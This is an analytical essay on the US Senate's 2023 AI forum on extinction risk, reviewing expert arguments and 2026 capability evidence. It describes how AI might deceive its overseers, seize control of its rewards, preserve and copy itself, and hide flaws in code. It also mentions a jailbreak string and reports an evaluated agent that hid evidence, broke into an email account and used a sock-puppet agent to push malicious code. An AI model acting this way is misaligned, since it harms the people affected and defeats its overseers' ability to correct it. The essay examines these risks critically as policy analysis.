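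Schumer told reporters that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected, but he did not name them. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* also reports that he described the panel as calmer than the many experts who had warned about AI in public. Other attendees told the newspaper that the guests were clearly divided between those more convinced of the threat from AGI and those who doubted that AGI would exist any time soon. Both accounts can be true, since a divided group could still have included fewer alarmed people than Schumer had expected.

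Young told reporters that it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", but that there were many gradations in between. He wanted a shared vocabulary and "a methodology for measuring the different risk levels". A p(doom) provides only part of this, because it expresses the likelihood of doom on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent but doesn't measure the severity of lesser disasters. A disaster that killed a million people might not count. Young did not say whether he wanted to measure how likely disasters were, how bad they would be, or both.

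In March 2024, Casado asked Young the p(doom) question, and Young answered "low, but not non-existent". He said that most doomsday scenarios were unlikely but would do great harm, and that the country should hedge against them, starting by studying them better. Casado then asked whether p(doom) was greater with or without AI. Young expected some "unsteadiness" in the short run while people learned countermeasures, but thought AI could lower the risk in the long run. Casado agreed, but did not tell the audience his own answer from December.

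Schumer has still not given a figure of his own. In May 2024 he explained why he had held a forum on doomsday scenarios, in the Washington AI Network's *Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Interview with Tammy Haddad* (2024). He said some people argued that even "a 10% chance" of somebody using AI to create a virus that wiped out humanity would be reason enough to stop. When Haddad suggested that there was too much talk about doomsday, he replied that the fears get worse if nobody discusses them. He compared the subject to UFOs, on which he had a bill to make the Defense Department disclose more of what it knew.

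## The case that loss of control could end in extinction

Guests had about thirty seconds each to answer Schumer's question, but Malo Bourgon, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had already explained their fears at length in written statements. All three argued that companies were trying to build AI more capable than people without knowing how to control it. They reasoned roughly that AI surpasses people at most mental work, nobody can make sure it has the right goals, people then fail to stop it, and humanity may not survive, though someone can accept the early steps and still reject the last one.

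### AI that surpasses people

Bourgon argued by analogy with chess, where machines soon outplayed every human once researchers automated the game, and stayed ahead. He expected the same with scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power, which he called "just more tasks we can automate", and saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. He admitted that dates were hard to forecast, but wrote that a growing number of researchers thought general human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade.

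*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) gave a range of a few years to a few decades for AGI. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) was more cautious about the language models of the day. Russell thought they were probably one piece of the AGI puzzle, but that nobody knew which other pieces were missing. He thought the models were hard to judge because an answer that looks original may be a blend of existing texts, and people have no experience with a system that has absorbed thousands of times more text than any human. He still wanted governments to prepare, because preparing too early does far less harm than preparing too late.

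One weakness of the chess comparison is that chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from each result. Research and political strategy have no comparably clear result to learn from. AI might therefore surpass people at chess and programming but never at running a company or a war.

Bourgon could reply that AI no longer advanced one task at a time, since the same language model could already translate, write poetry and program. Bengio added that AI need not be better at everything to be dangerous. A system that could design a lethal, highly transmissible virus would be a threat even if it struggled with other tasks. But this example supports concerns about misuse more than concerns about loss of control.

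### Goals that nobody can check

Bourgon wrote that developers "grow" AI systems more than they build them. They design a training procedure, which then adjusts trillions of numbers until the system performs well. Developers can read every number but cannot tell why the system gives a particular answer. Bourgon concluded that they cannot make sure the system's goals match people's. After over a decade of alignment research, his institute thought humanity was "nowhere near" a solution, which might take generations.

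People can safely use things they don't understand if experience shows what those things do, as doctors did with aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Experience is a good guide to a drug because the drug cannot act differently when doctors are watching. Russell and Bengio both expected that a capable AI with the wrong goals might deceive people, in which case good test results would be less reassuring than they are for a drug.

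Russell described how an AI system's goal could cause harm even if its developers chose it. In the traditional approach to AI, a person supplies a fixed objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. He compared the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He gave the early example of social media algorithms that maximise clicks and had learned to manipulate users. A more intelligent system with a badly chosen objective could acquire resources, deceive people and prevent them from interfering.

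He thought language models were worse because nobody knows what their objectives are. Developers train them to imitate human writing, so they may absorb human goals, and nobody can determine which goals or when those goals might become active.

Language models also weaken the Midas argument, however. A chatbot trained on the story can predict that nobody wants their dinner turned to gold, so it is less likely to misunderstand a wish. The reply is that a system can predict what people want without aiming to provide it. The goals it absorbs from human writing could include kindness as well as ambition. Russell's argument here is about our ignorance of which goals a system will have, which is a good reason for caution but no reason to think that harmful goals are more likely than harmless ones.

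Bengio gave three ways in which AI could end up with harmful goals:

- Somebody deliberately tells a powerful AI to put its own survival first. Bengio wrote that some AI researchers openly wanted more intelligent machines to replace humanity, and he thought that acting on this aim should be a crime.
- Developers try to build in good goals and safety limits but fail. Researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question without restrictions, including how to build weapons.
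- Training teaches the system to value the reward itself. A capable enough system might then take control from its operators so that it could supply its own rewards.

Bengio wrote that theoretical results show that the last of these happens once a system is capable enough. Such results rest on assumptions about how the system reasons, and real training might produce a system that reasons differently. A child whose parents praise sharing may come to like sharing, rather than scheme to get praise. If AI training works more like that, a system could keep the habits that earned it rewards and have no interest in controlling the rewards themselves. But Bengio's wider case does not depend on the theory, since any one of the three routes would be enough. The deliberate route needs only a sufficiently powerful AI and one person who wants to misuse it.

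### Why people might fail to stop it

Unplugging a dangerous system, a common suggestion, might not stop it. Bengio expected an AI with harmful goals to have a reason to preserve itself, whatever those goals were. It might copy itself around the world like a computer worm, or hide security flaws in the software people ask it to write. Russell noted that it would not need a body, because software can already send emails, order DNA and hire people.

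Developers might also not want to unplug the AI, because they have bad intentions or are earning too much from it. Bengio described a slower loss of control too, similar to Cotra's scenario, in which organisations hand decisions to AI because their competitors do. Checking those decisions takes time and money, so human oversight shrinks without anyone deciding to give it up.

It seems more likely, though, that weaker AI systems would try to gain power and fail long before any system could defeat all of humanity. People would then improve their defences, perhaps with the help of other AI. But a system able to plan might wait until it could win, and companies might carry on after a warning. Bourgon called the financial incentive to build more capable models "nigh-insurmountable", even when those models pose severe risks.

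### From lost control to extinction

The last step gets the least argument. Bourgon supports his claim that extinction is the most likely outcome mainly by comparing it to the mass extinction of other species that people have caused over 10,000 years. He attributes that extinction to human goals conflicting with what those species needed, not to hatred.

But many species have survived alongside people. Some, such as dogs and wheat, have done well because people find them useful, and people protect others even when it means giving something up. An AI in control of the world might likewise leave humanity a smaller place in it. Bourgon's side can answer that people depend on other living things and often care about them, while an AI might do neither. It would need no food or breathable air, so it could ruin the environment for people without harming itself. This makes extinction possible, but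 it is the most likely outcome only if the AI would also care almost nothing for people and its goals would require the land and resources they live on. Bourgon did not argue for either claim in his five pages.

Bengio made a weaker claim that is easier to defend. He called catastrophic outcomes "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", and acknowledged that no one could be fully confident about dangers researchers had not reproduced in a laboratory. Russell wrote that development on its current path posed "an unacceptable risk", up to and including extinction. He gave no odds, in line with his view that doom is a decision problem.

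The gap between Bourgon and Bengio is smaller than it looks, because Bourgon assumes that developers go ahead without solving alignment, while Bengio's 20 per cent from July 2023 had no such condition. They do seem to disagree about alignment, which Bourgon thought could take generations to solve, whereas Bengio wanted a research programme that would produce aligned AI in time to help defend people.

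### Danger even if control works

Bengio also feared AI that did exactly what its owners asked. Whoever controlled it could use it to gain economic, political or military dominance, and he pointed out that democratic checks and balances exist to prevent such a concentration of power. This danger doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own, but it leads less directly to extinction, since a dictator with an obedient AI would probably want some people left to rule over.

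Competition between developers might keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. Bengio agreed that a single system far ahead of the others would be dangerous, but he did not want developers to release the most capable models to everyone, because terrorists could use them.

### What they wanted Congress to do

All three wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous system. The table compares their main proposals.

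| | Bourgon | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A new office licenses the most advanced development | Developers show that a system is safe before full training and use | Developers show that a system is safe before release |
| Emergency stop | The government's AI Safety Institute can halt development in a national security emergency | The regulator holds a one-way off-switch | Regulators can activate termination code in every copy of an open model |
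| Computing power | A registry records the location, owner and use of advanced chips | Developers register systems that need very large amounts of computing power | Hardware prevents unsafe systems from running |
| Other countries | A coalition agrees not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe | Countries harmonise their rules, and democracies fund several public laboratories | An international body coordinates policy, alongside joint safety research |

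Bengio compared proving that an AI system is safe to getting a new drug approved, where the company has to supply the evidence. But a drug has a specific purpose, while a general AI system can do almost anything. Russell conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement. He suggested starting with a few "red lines" that no system may cross, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. By his own account, chatbots had already defamed real people, so strict enforcement would have taken existing products off the market. Russell thought such rules would push developers to make their systems more predictable, but he accepted that a system could meet them all and still do harm.

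The off-switch would help if a developer refused to shut down a profitable system, but it would do little against an AI that had copied itself onto computers beyond the regulator's reach. That is why Bengio also wanted controls to detect and prevent copying.

One objection to Bourgon's coalition is that countries outside it would keep developing powerful AI. He proposed denying them advanced chips, which are hard to make and hard to develop AI without. Members would keep their own chips in a limited number of large, monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The plan would fail if powerful AI no longer needed a great many chips, or if a rival stole a finished model. Bourgon wrote in a footnote to the Senate's copy of his *Written statement* (2023) that company executives had admitted they could not protect their systems from determined states.

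In another footnote, Bourgon criticised President Biden's October 2023 executive order for requiring companies to report the results of their safety tests without clearly requiring them to run any. He pointed out that a reporting rule on its own gives companies a reason not to test.

The sharpest disagreement is over Bengio's public laboratories. He wanted several so that if one AGI went rogue, the others could help defend people. By Bourgon's reasoning, each laboratory would be another place where people could lose control. If researchers can solve alignment soon, several laboratories are safer than one, but if it takes generations, each laboratory adds to the danger.

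### The speed of progress by late 2026

Bourgon's 2023 claim that AI would soon surpass people was a forecast, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has since measured part of the progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's "time horizon" as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 later reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time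 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tested. But errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon estimated at 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

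*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of the trend therefore makes progress look faster than it was. 2026 models are well past that range.

A bigger problem is that the tasks leave out work that a computer can't easily check. Developers have made the most progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model for it. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the objection to the chess comparison still has some force.

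The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implied that in September 2026 the best models could complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that Naam drew from data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. Some of the gap may come from staff giving AI impossible tasks, a possibility Naam also considers. But even a much smaller gap would count against the idea that a model with a long time horizon on benchmarks can replace a researcher for days at a time.

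Bengio had also warned that AI might build more advanced AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with the research probably explains most of the speed-up.

The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

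If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement could make the next one come sooner, a process known as an intelligence explosion. The researcher Tom Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

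This argument doesn't imply that the AI of 2026 could already take over. Bourgon wrote in 2023 that existing systems posed no existential threat. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

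### Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed, and hoped that governments would slow it down.

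A few days later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he puts the risk of a takeover within a year at around 10 per cent, and higher if developers take no precautions that significantly slow them down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He also sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace.

These estimates are much clearer than the answers Schumer received, because Christiano said what he meant by a takeover, when it might happen and under what conditions. They are still one expert's judgement, and they are estimates of takeover rather than extinction. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but he counted the end of human self-government as a disaster even if everyone survived.

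Christiano also described a case of the behaviour that Bengio and Russell had feared. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his account of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task. When the software's maintainer obstructed the agent, it hid evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and set up a second agent that posed as a user to argue for the code.

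This is good evidence that an AI can deceive people who obstruct it. It is weaker evidence for a takeover, because the agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and people found out what it had done. It looks like the kind of early failure that optimists expect to serve as a warning, but companies may not act on such warnings. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano wrote in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

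He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. Bourgon had pointed out this weakness in his footnote three years earlier. A pause would also be costly for OpenAI, so commercial interest does not explain Christiano's alarm well.

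Alignment remains unsolved, as Bourgon assumed. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. He also hopes AI systems will find a solution during the period of fastest progress. People would then have to judge a solution proposed by systems they did not yet know how to trust.

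## The case that fears of extinction are overblown

Three guests at the eighth forum thought that talk of extinction was distracting senators from more useful work. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the AI lab Google Brain, saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz considered doomsday predictions themselves dangerous. Hodan Omaar of ITIF was less dismissive and wanted policymakers to study the risk and discuss it more calmly.

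### Laws for uses rather than models

*Written Statement of Andrew Ng* compares AI to the electric motor. A motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application of it. Nobody can say how dangerous motors are in general, but a regulator can list what might go wrong with a car. Ng wanted Congress to regulate AI the same way, with rules for medical devices, lending software, self-driving cars and social media but none for the underlying models.

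President Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated the computing power used to train a model as a sign of its risk. Ng objected that this was like regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. He proposed stricter rules for applications that are more dangerous or reach more people. A chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter requirements than a research project with 100, and the largest platforms would have to give information to government agencies, academics and journalists.

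The motor comparison suits harms that depend on what people do with AI. It suits loss of control less well, because motors don't pursue goals, and a model might do harm inside a company before anyone turns it into a product. Reach is also a poor guide to some dangers, since a terrorist would need only one copy of a system that could design a deadly virus. Bengio preferred a comparison with uranium, which governments track before anyone makes a weapon from it. He defended computing power as a rough proxy because regulators often have to decide which systems to watch before anybody knows what they can do. Ng could answer that AI has far more harmless uses than uranium, so tracking it would burden many more people, although a high enough threshold would spare most of them.

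### Vivid dangers and the costs of fear

Ng quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that when people are asked how likely a tsunami in California is, they picture one and so tend to overestimate the chance. People also give too much weight to very small probabilities. Ng thought that even AI scientists made these mistakes, and that averaging their opinions would not correct them.

This is a good reason to distrust a p(doom) produced in thirty seconds, but it does not show how large the risk is. People can also underrate a disaster they have never lived through, as many governments did with pandemics before 2020.

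Ng also complained that most arguments for extinction "boil down to 'it could happen'". He wrote that he could no more disprove them than prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. Bengio and Russell had gone beyond bare possibility by describing how training might produce harmful goals and why people might fail to stop the system. But neither could show how likely each step was, and Ng was right that his side can't be expected to prove a negative.

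Fear of extinction can also do harm. Ng knew of students who avoided AI because they did not want to contribute to human extinction, and he worried that Congress and the White House would neglect products that were already risky. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) warned that misguided rules would hold back useful products and divert money from cybersecurity and the protection of consumer data. But most of these effects are harmful only if the fear is mistaken. If the risk is real, a student who avoids AI may be making a reasonable choice, and senators are right to spend time on the question.

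Ng's point about benefits does not depend on that. AI might reduce other catastrophic risks, for example by speeding up the response to a pandemic, so he wanted any estimate of the danger from AI to also count any risks it reduces.

Ng was also sceptical about bioweapons. He compared the laboratory work behind a weapon to winning an Olympic medal, which remains very difficult even though ChatGPT can tell someone to find a good coach and train hard. He also expected an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would be producing many new cures cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could produce a disease. Russell cited research in which an AI drug-discovery system, with trivial changes, proposed thousands of new and highly toxic compounds. This supports Ng's point about laboratory work, since a proposed compound is not yet a weapon. But it weakens his argument about an early warning,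 because a cure has to meet standards of safety and effectiveness that don't apply to a poison.

### Omaar's particle accelerator

The investor Ian Hogarth popularised the phrase "God-like AI" in a newspaper article in April 2023. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar said such language polarised the debate, and compared it to the scare over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN. Journalists nicknamed the collider the "God machine", and people feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Some physicists encouraged these fears, including two who wrote in 2001 that such colliders could be "black hole factories". The collider started up in 2008 and no dangerous black hole appeared.

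One false alarm is weak evidence that the next will be false too. Physicists had evidence that particle colliders wouldn't destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had struck it at higher energies for billions of years without doing so. AI researchers have no similar natural experiment with machines more capable than people.

In any case, Omaar concluded from her comparison only that policymakers cannot know which experts are right about AGI, so they have to take the possible risks into account. She also named three ways in which advanced AI might cause an existential disaster: by accident, through deliberate misuse, or by upsetting a balance such as nuclear deterrence, for example if it helped one country find another's missiles.

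Her main proposal was an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it and plan whom to notify if anybody built it. She preferred this to a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which might force a brittle consensus on a field with little research behind it. The institute would at least have given senators a shared definition of the AGI Schumer was asking about. But companies would take part voluntarily, and a warning issued only once AGI exists might come too late if people lose control of it quickly.

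### Ng's estimate of one in 10 million

Ng wanted to replace gut feelings about doom with Fermi estimates. A Fermi estimate splits a hard question into steps, assigns a guess to each and multiplies them. Ng worked through an example for the chance that AI "takes over" and causes human extinction within 100 years:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng put this at less than 0.1 per cent.
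2. Other leading AI systems fail to spot the rogue system and raise the alarm or stop it. He put this at less than 1 per cent.
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps by getting access to nuclear weapons or by manipulating people into using them. He put this at less than 1 per cent.

The product is his estimate:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

For the first step, Ng imagined an AI that is asked to reduce carbon emissions and decides to kill the people who cause them. He thought this unlikely because existing systems had already learned that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. For the third step, he argued that killing every human would probably mean making the Earth uninhabitable, which would be very hard even for a future AI.

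He said the calculation was hypothetical and was meant to illustrate a method "rather than give a definitive answer". He admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable, but he thought the risk of this scenario was tiny whatever the exact figure.

The first guess holds only if the risk from each system is very small. If companies release ten leading systems a year, there will be 1,000 over the century, and a total risk of 0.1 per cent means an average risk of about one in a million per system. Ng's evidence came from the chatbots of 2023, which may be a poor guide to the systems of later decades.

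Ng also converted his result into a waiting time of about a billion years, which assumes that every century is equally dangerous. The first century with AI more capable than people could be much more dangerous than later ones, when people either know how to control it or have already failed to.

### Four ways to test the estimate

The table shows how Ng's result changes under other assumptions. The replacement figures are illustrations, just as his were.

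| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Ng's own guesses | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 per cent at every step | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The later steps become likelier once a system has gone rogue | 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ten separate routes, each as likely as Ng's | about 10 × 0.0000001 | about 1 in 1 million |
| A 1 per cent chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 per cent | 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0000001 | about 1 in 10,000 |

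Putting 10 per cent at each of the three steps gives 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Ng's answer, although no single guess rises more than a hundredfold. Disagreements about each step therefore multiply into a much larger one about the total. Ng could reply that nobody has justified 10 per cent any better than he justified 1 per cent, and that even 1 in 1,000 is far below what the most worried researchers believe. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger put the chance at over 10 per cent within a decade, which is more than a million times Ng's figure for a century. Three equal steps would each need a probability of about 46 per cent to produce 10 per cent. But a 1 in 1,000 chance that all eight billion people die still means eight million expected deaths, which would justify a serious effort at prevention.

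**Dependence between steps.** Multiplying the guesses gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a leading system has gone rogue and its developers have not noticed. Rival systems trained with similar methods may have the same fault or be no better at noticing. A system clever enough to fool them all is also more likely to find a way to kill people. So the second and third steps may be quite likely in the few cases where the first one happens, even if they look very unlikely on their own.

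Ng described his later steps as responses to "the rogue actor", so he may have had this in mind. His best reply is that a rogue system would have to hide from many companies, universities and governments at once, not all of which use the same methods. Bengio's proposal for several public laboratories rests on a similar hope, since he wanted their AI systems to defend people if one of them went rogue. But his defence depended on laboratories that governments had yet to build, while Ng assumed that existing trends would provide one.

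Ng's three steps describe only one way AI could cause extinction. Bengio described others, in which a person deliberately gives a powerful AI a destructive goal, organisations gradually hand over control, or AI systems form coalitions with people and with one another. In the last case, other leading systems might help the rogue AI instead of stopping it. The overall risk is at least as high as the risk from the most likely route, so a low estimate for one route does not show that the overall risk of extinction is low.

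Ng has a fairly strong reply here. Ten more scenarios as unlikely as his would still bring the total probability to only about one in a million, so his critics have to show that at least one scenario is much more probable. His point about vivid dangers also applies, because a detailed story can seem more likely the longer someone thinks about it. He accepted that other scenarios needed their own estimates and wanted government agencies to make them.

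A result as small as 1 in 10 million is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that Ng has described the problem correctly, but thinks the risk would be 1 per cent if he has not, should put the total risk at about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that Ng is mistaken, so making the three guesses even smaller would hardly change it.

Ng could object that this reasoning works for any far-fetched danger, including his example of aliens. If the government assumed a 1 per cent chance that sceptics were badly wrong about each one, it would have to prepare for thousands of imaginary disasters. He would have a point, so the doubt needs other support. For AI, there is some, because researchers who know the technology well disagree with Ng about how such systems will behave, and he called his own assumptions debatable.

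The tests show that Ng's method cannot justify a figure as low as 1 in 10 million while the inputs are this uncertain. The tests do not produce a better number. Unlike Schumer's thirty-second question, though, Ng's method does make people say which step they disagree about.

### The dispute over open models

Ng and Casado also opposed restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Casado compared open software to scientific peer review, because thousands or even millions of people search it for flaws that might stay hidden for years in a closed product. Ng likewise wrote that some of the most secure software is open because people quickly find and repair its flaws, and he expected open AI to be safer for the same reason. Casado added that universities could not afford to build large models, and that heavy rules would leave AI to a few large companies and help China catch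 up.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a programmer can read software line by line, while a model consists mostly of numbers whose meaning nobody knows. Casado wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem", but didn't name any. In a statement for the same meeting, Russell called the insides of such models "largely impossible to understand". Outsiders can still run experiments on an open model, so openness helps them find some faults even if they can't read it.

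Russell thought open models greatly increased the risks from AI, because bad actors can use them freely and can easily remove their safeguards. He cited an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign, which cost about $20 million, would cost closer to $1,000 with AI. Bengio added that once a powerful model is on countless machines, nobody can tell the government where it is or what people are doing with it. He also saw benefits in openness, but wanted a regulator rather than a company's chief executive to decide whether they outweigh the dangers.

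Russell wanted every open copy of a model to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. This has a similar problem to the safeguards he criticised, because someone who can strip out a model's safety training could probably strip out that code too. If so, releasing a model is close to irreversible, which makes Bengio's proposal to decide beforehand more practical.

Schumer leaned towards openness in his summary of the meeting. The condition he attached to his point about open-source competition was that leading companies should become more open. He did not mention the objections that Bengio and Russell had put in writing. *Schumer stresses role of open-source AI development to avoid 'doomsday' scenarios* (Weber, 2023) reports that he also said open source had been "a big part of every discussion we've had", so he may have been summing up opinion from several forums.

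### AI and software flaws in 2026

Events have since tested one of Ng's claims. Ng wrote that if AI makes software flaws easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender", who can repair them. His one exception was an attacker with much better AI than its victim, such as a foreign state attacking a regional bank.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. The Batch's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Problem, Dark DNA Unveiled, Pitfalls for Assistive Models* describes one in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, that allowed attackers to crash computers and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. That delay counts against Casado's belief that the open-source community finds such flaws rapidly. The case fits Ng's claim better, since AI found the flaw and the developers repaired it.

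Microsoft patched a record 570 flaws in one month of 2026 and about 620 the next. On his blog, Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called this "a good example of AI helping the defenders more than the attackers". Google and other companies also published record numbers of flaws. But patch counts leave out the flaws that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about 100 other organisations warned in an open letter that the time left to fix flaws was shrinking, because they expected a wave of AI-enabled attacks.

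Developers must also repair the flaws that a model finds. When Anthropic announced the Mythos results, 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, according to The Batch. The model had found them only within the past month, and Anthropic had not yet reported how many it had confirmed, so some may not have been real. But an attacker who independently found a real flaw before developers repaired it could exploit it.

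Attackers were using AI too. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, explains that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these abilities out of the wrong hands. AI was also shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack, leaving defenders less time to install a fix. Uren agrees with the agencies and points to the progress of freely available open models, the kind that Russell feared bad actors would use.

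Ng's claim therefore looks plausible in the long run but too simple for the years in between. His own newsletter, The Batch, expected defenders to gain the advantage eventually, but warned that the transition would be "tricky" because advanced attackers might adopt new tools first. Ng treated an attacker with better AI than its victim as an exception, but that situation may be common for hospitals, small companies and anyone else who is slow to install updates.

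The dispute over open models affects which defenders can keep up with attackers. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that defenders need open tools because attackers already share their techniques, and that organisations can run open models on their own computers without sending private data elsewhere. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. But a small organisation could benefit from a free model as much as an attacker could, if it has someone with the time to act on the results.

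### What Casado and Ng have said since

Casado (2024) later argued in *a16z partner Martin Casado* that new AI laws should focus on "marginal risk", meaning a new class of danger that existing rules for computers cannot handle. He gave the example of internet worms, which forced governments to change their approach to security. Until research established such a risk from AI, he wanted to rely on existing law. He pointed out that people had once thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that much more powerful models had since done little harm.

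The GPT-2 example is a good reason to be careful about raising false alarms, but it is better evidence about the models of 2019 to 2024 than about later ones. The standard is also hard to meet before the damage is done. Bengio and Russell would put the burden of proof on the developer, so the two sides could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to allow a system.

Ng has kept to his position and added a historical argument. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) wrote that exaggerated fear of nuclear power held back its development, and that millions of people died early from air pollution from other energy sources. He feared a similar loss if alarm slowed AI down. At the second forum, Tegmark had blamed the nuclear industry's troubles on poor safety, so the same history can also support stricter rules. Ng also backed a White House proposal to stop states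 from limiting AI development. He wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction but deeply disagreed with them, and that the extinction argument had largely failed to persuade the public.

The argument resumed six months later, when a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, reached 150 million views. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng told Bloomberg TV the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". It also gives Ng's odds as 1 in 10 million, although Ng had offered that figure only to illustrate a method.

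The European Union had meanwhile rejected Ng's distinction between technology and applications. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models as well as particular uses. Constantin notes that the Act's list of systemic risks includes cyberattacks and weapons, which Ng takes seriously, as well as loss of control, which he dismisses.

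## The case for testing models and the case for putting present harms first

Several guests at the eighth forum gave advice that did not depend on the odds of extinction, so a senator could act on it without choosing between Bourgon and Ng. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI wanted developers to test new models for dangerous abilities and to tighten safeguards as those abilities grew. Janet Haven, Renée Cummings and Okezue Bell were more concerned about people AI was already harming.

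### How a test result triggers a safeguard

In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) expected fast progress because models improve predictably when developers make them larger and train them on more data. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so companies could afford to scale up much further. But he did not think the systems of 2023 were an imminent concern, and he acknowledged that making AI safe might be easy.

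Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, suits this uncertainty because it requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. If Anthropic's models improve faster than its safeguards, the company must pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards catch up. Kaplan thought this would give Anthropic a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because it could not build the next model without solving them.

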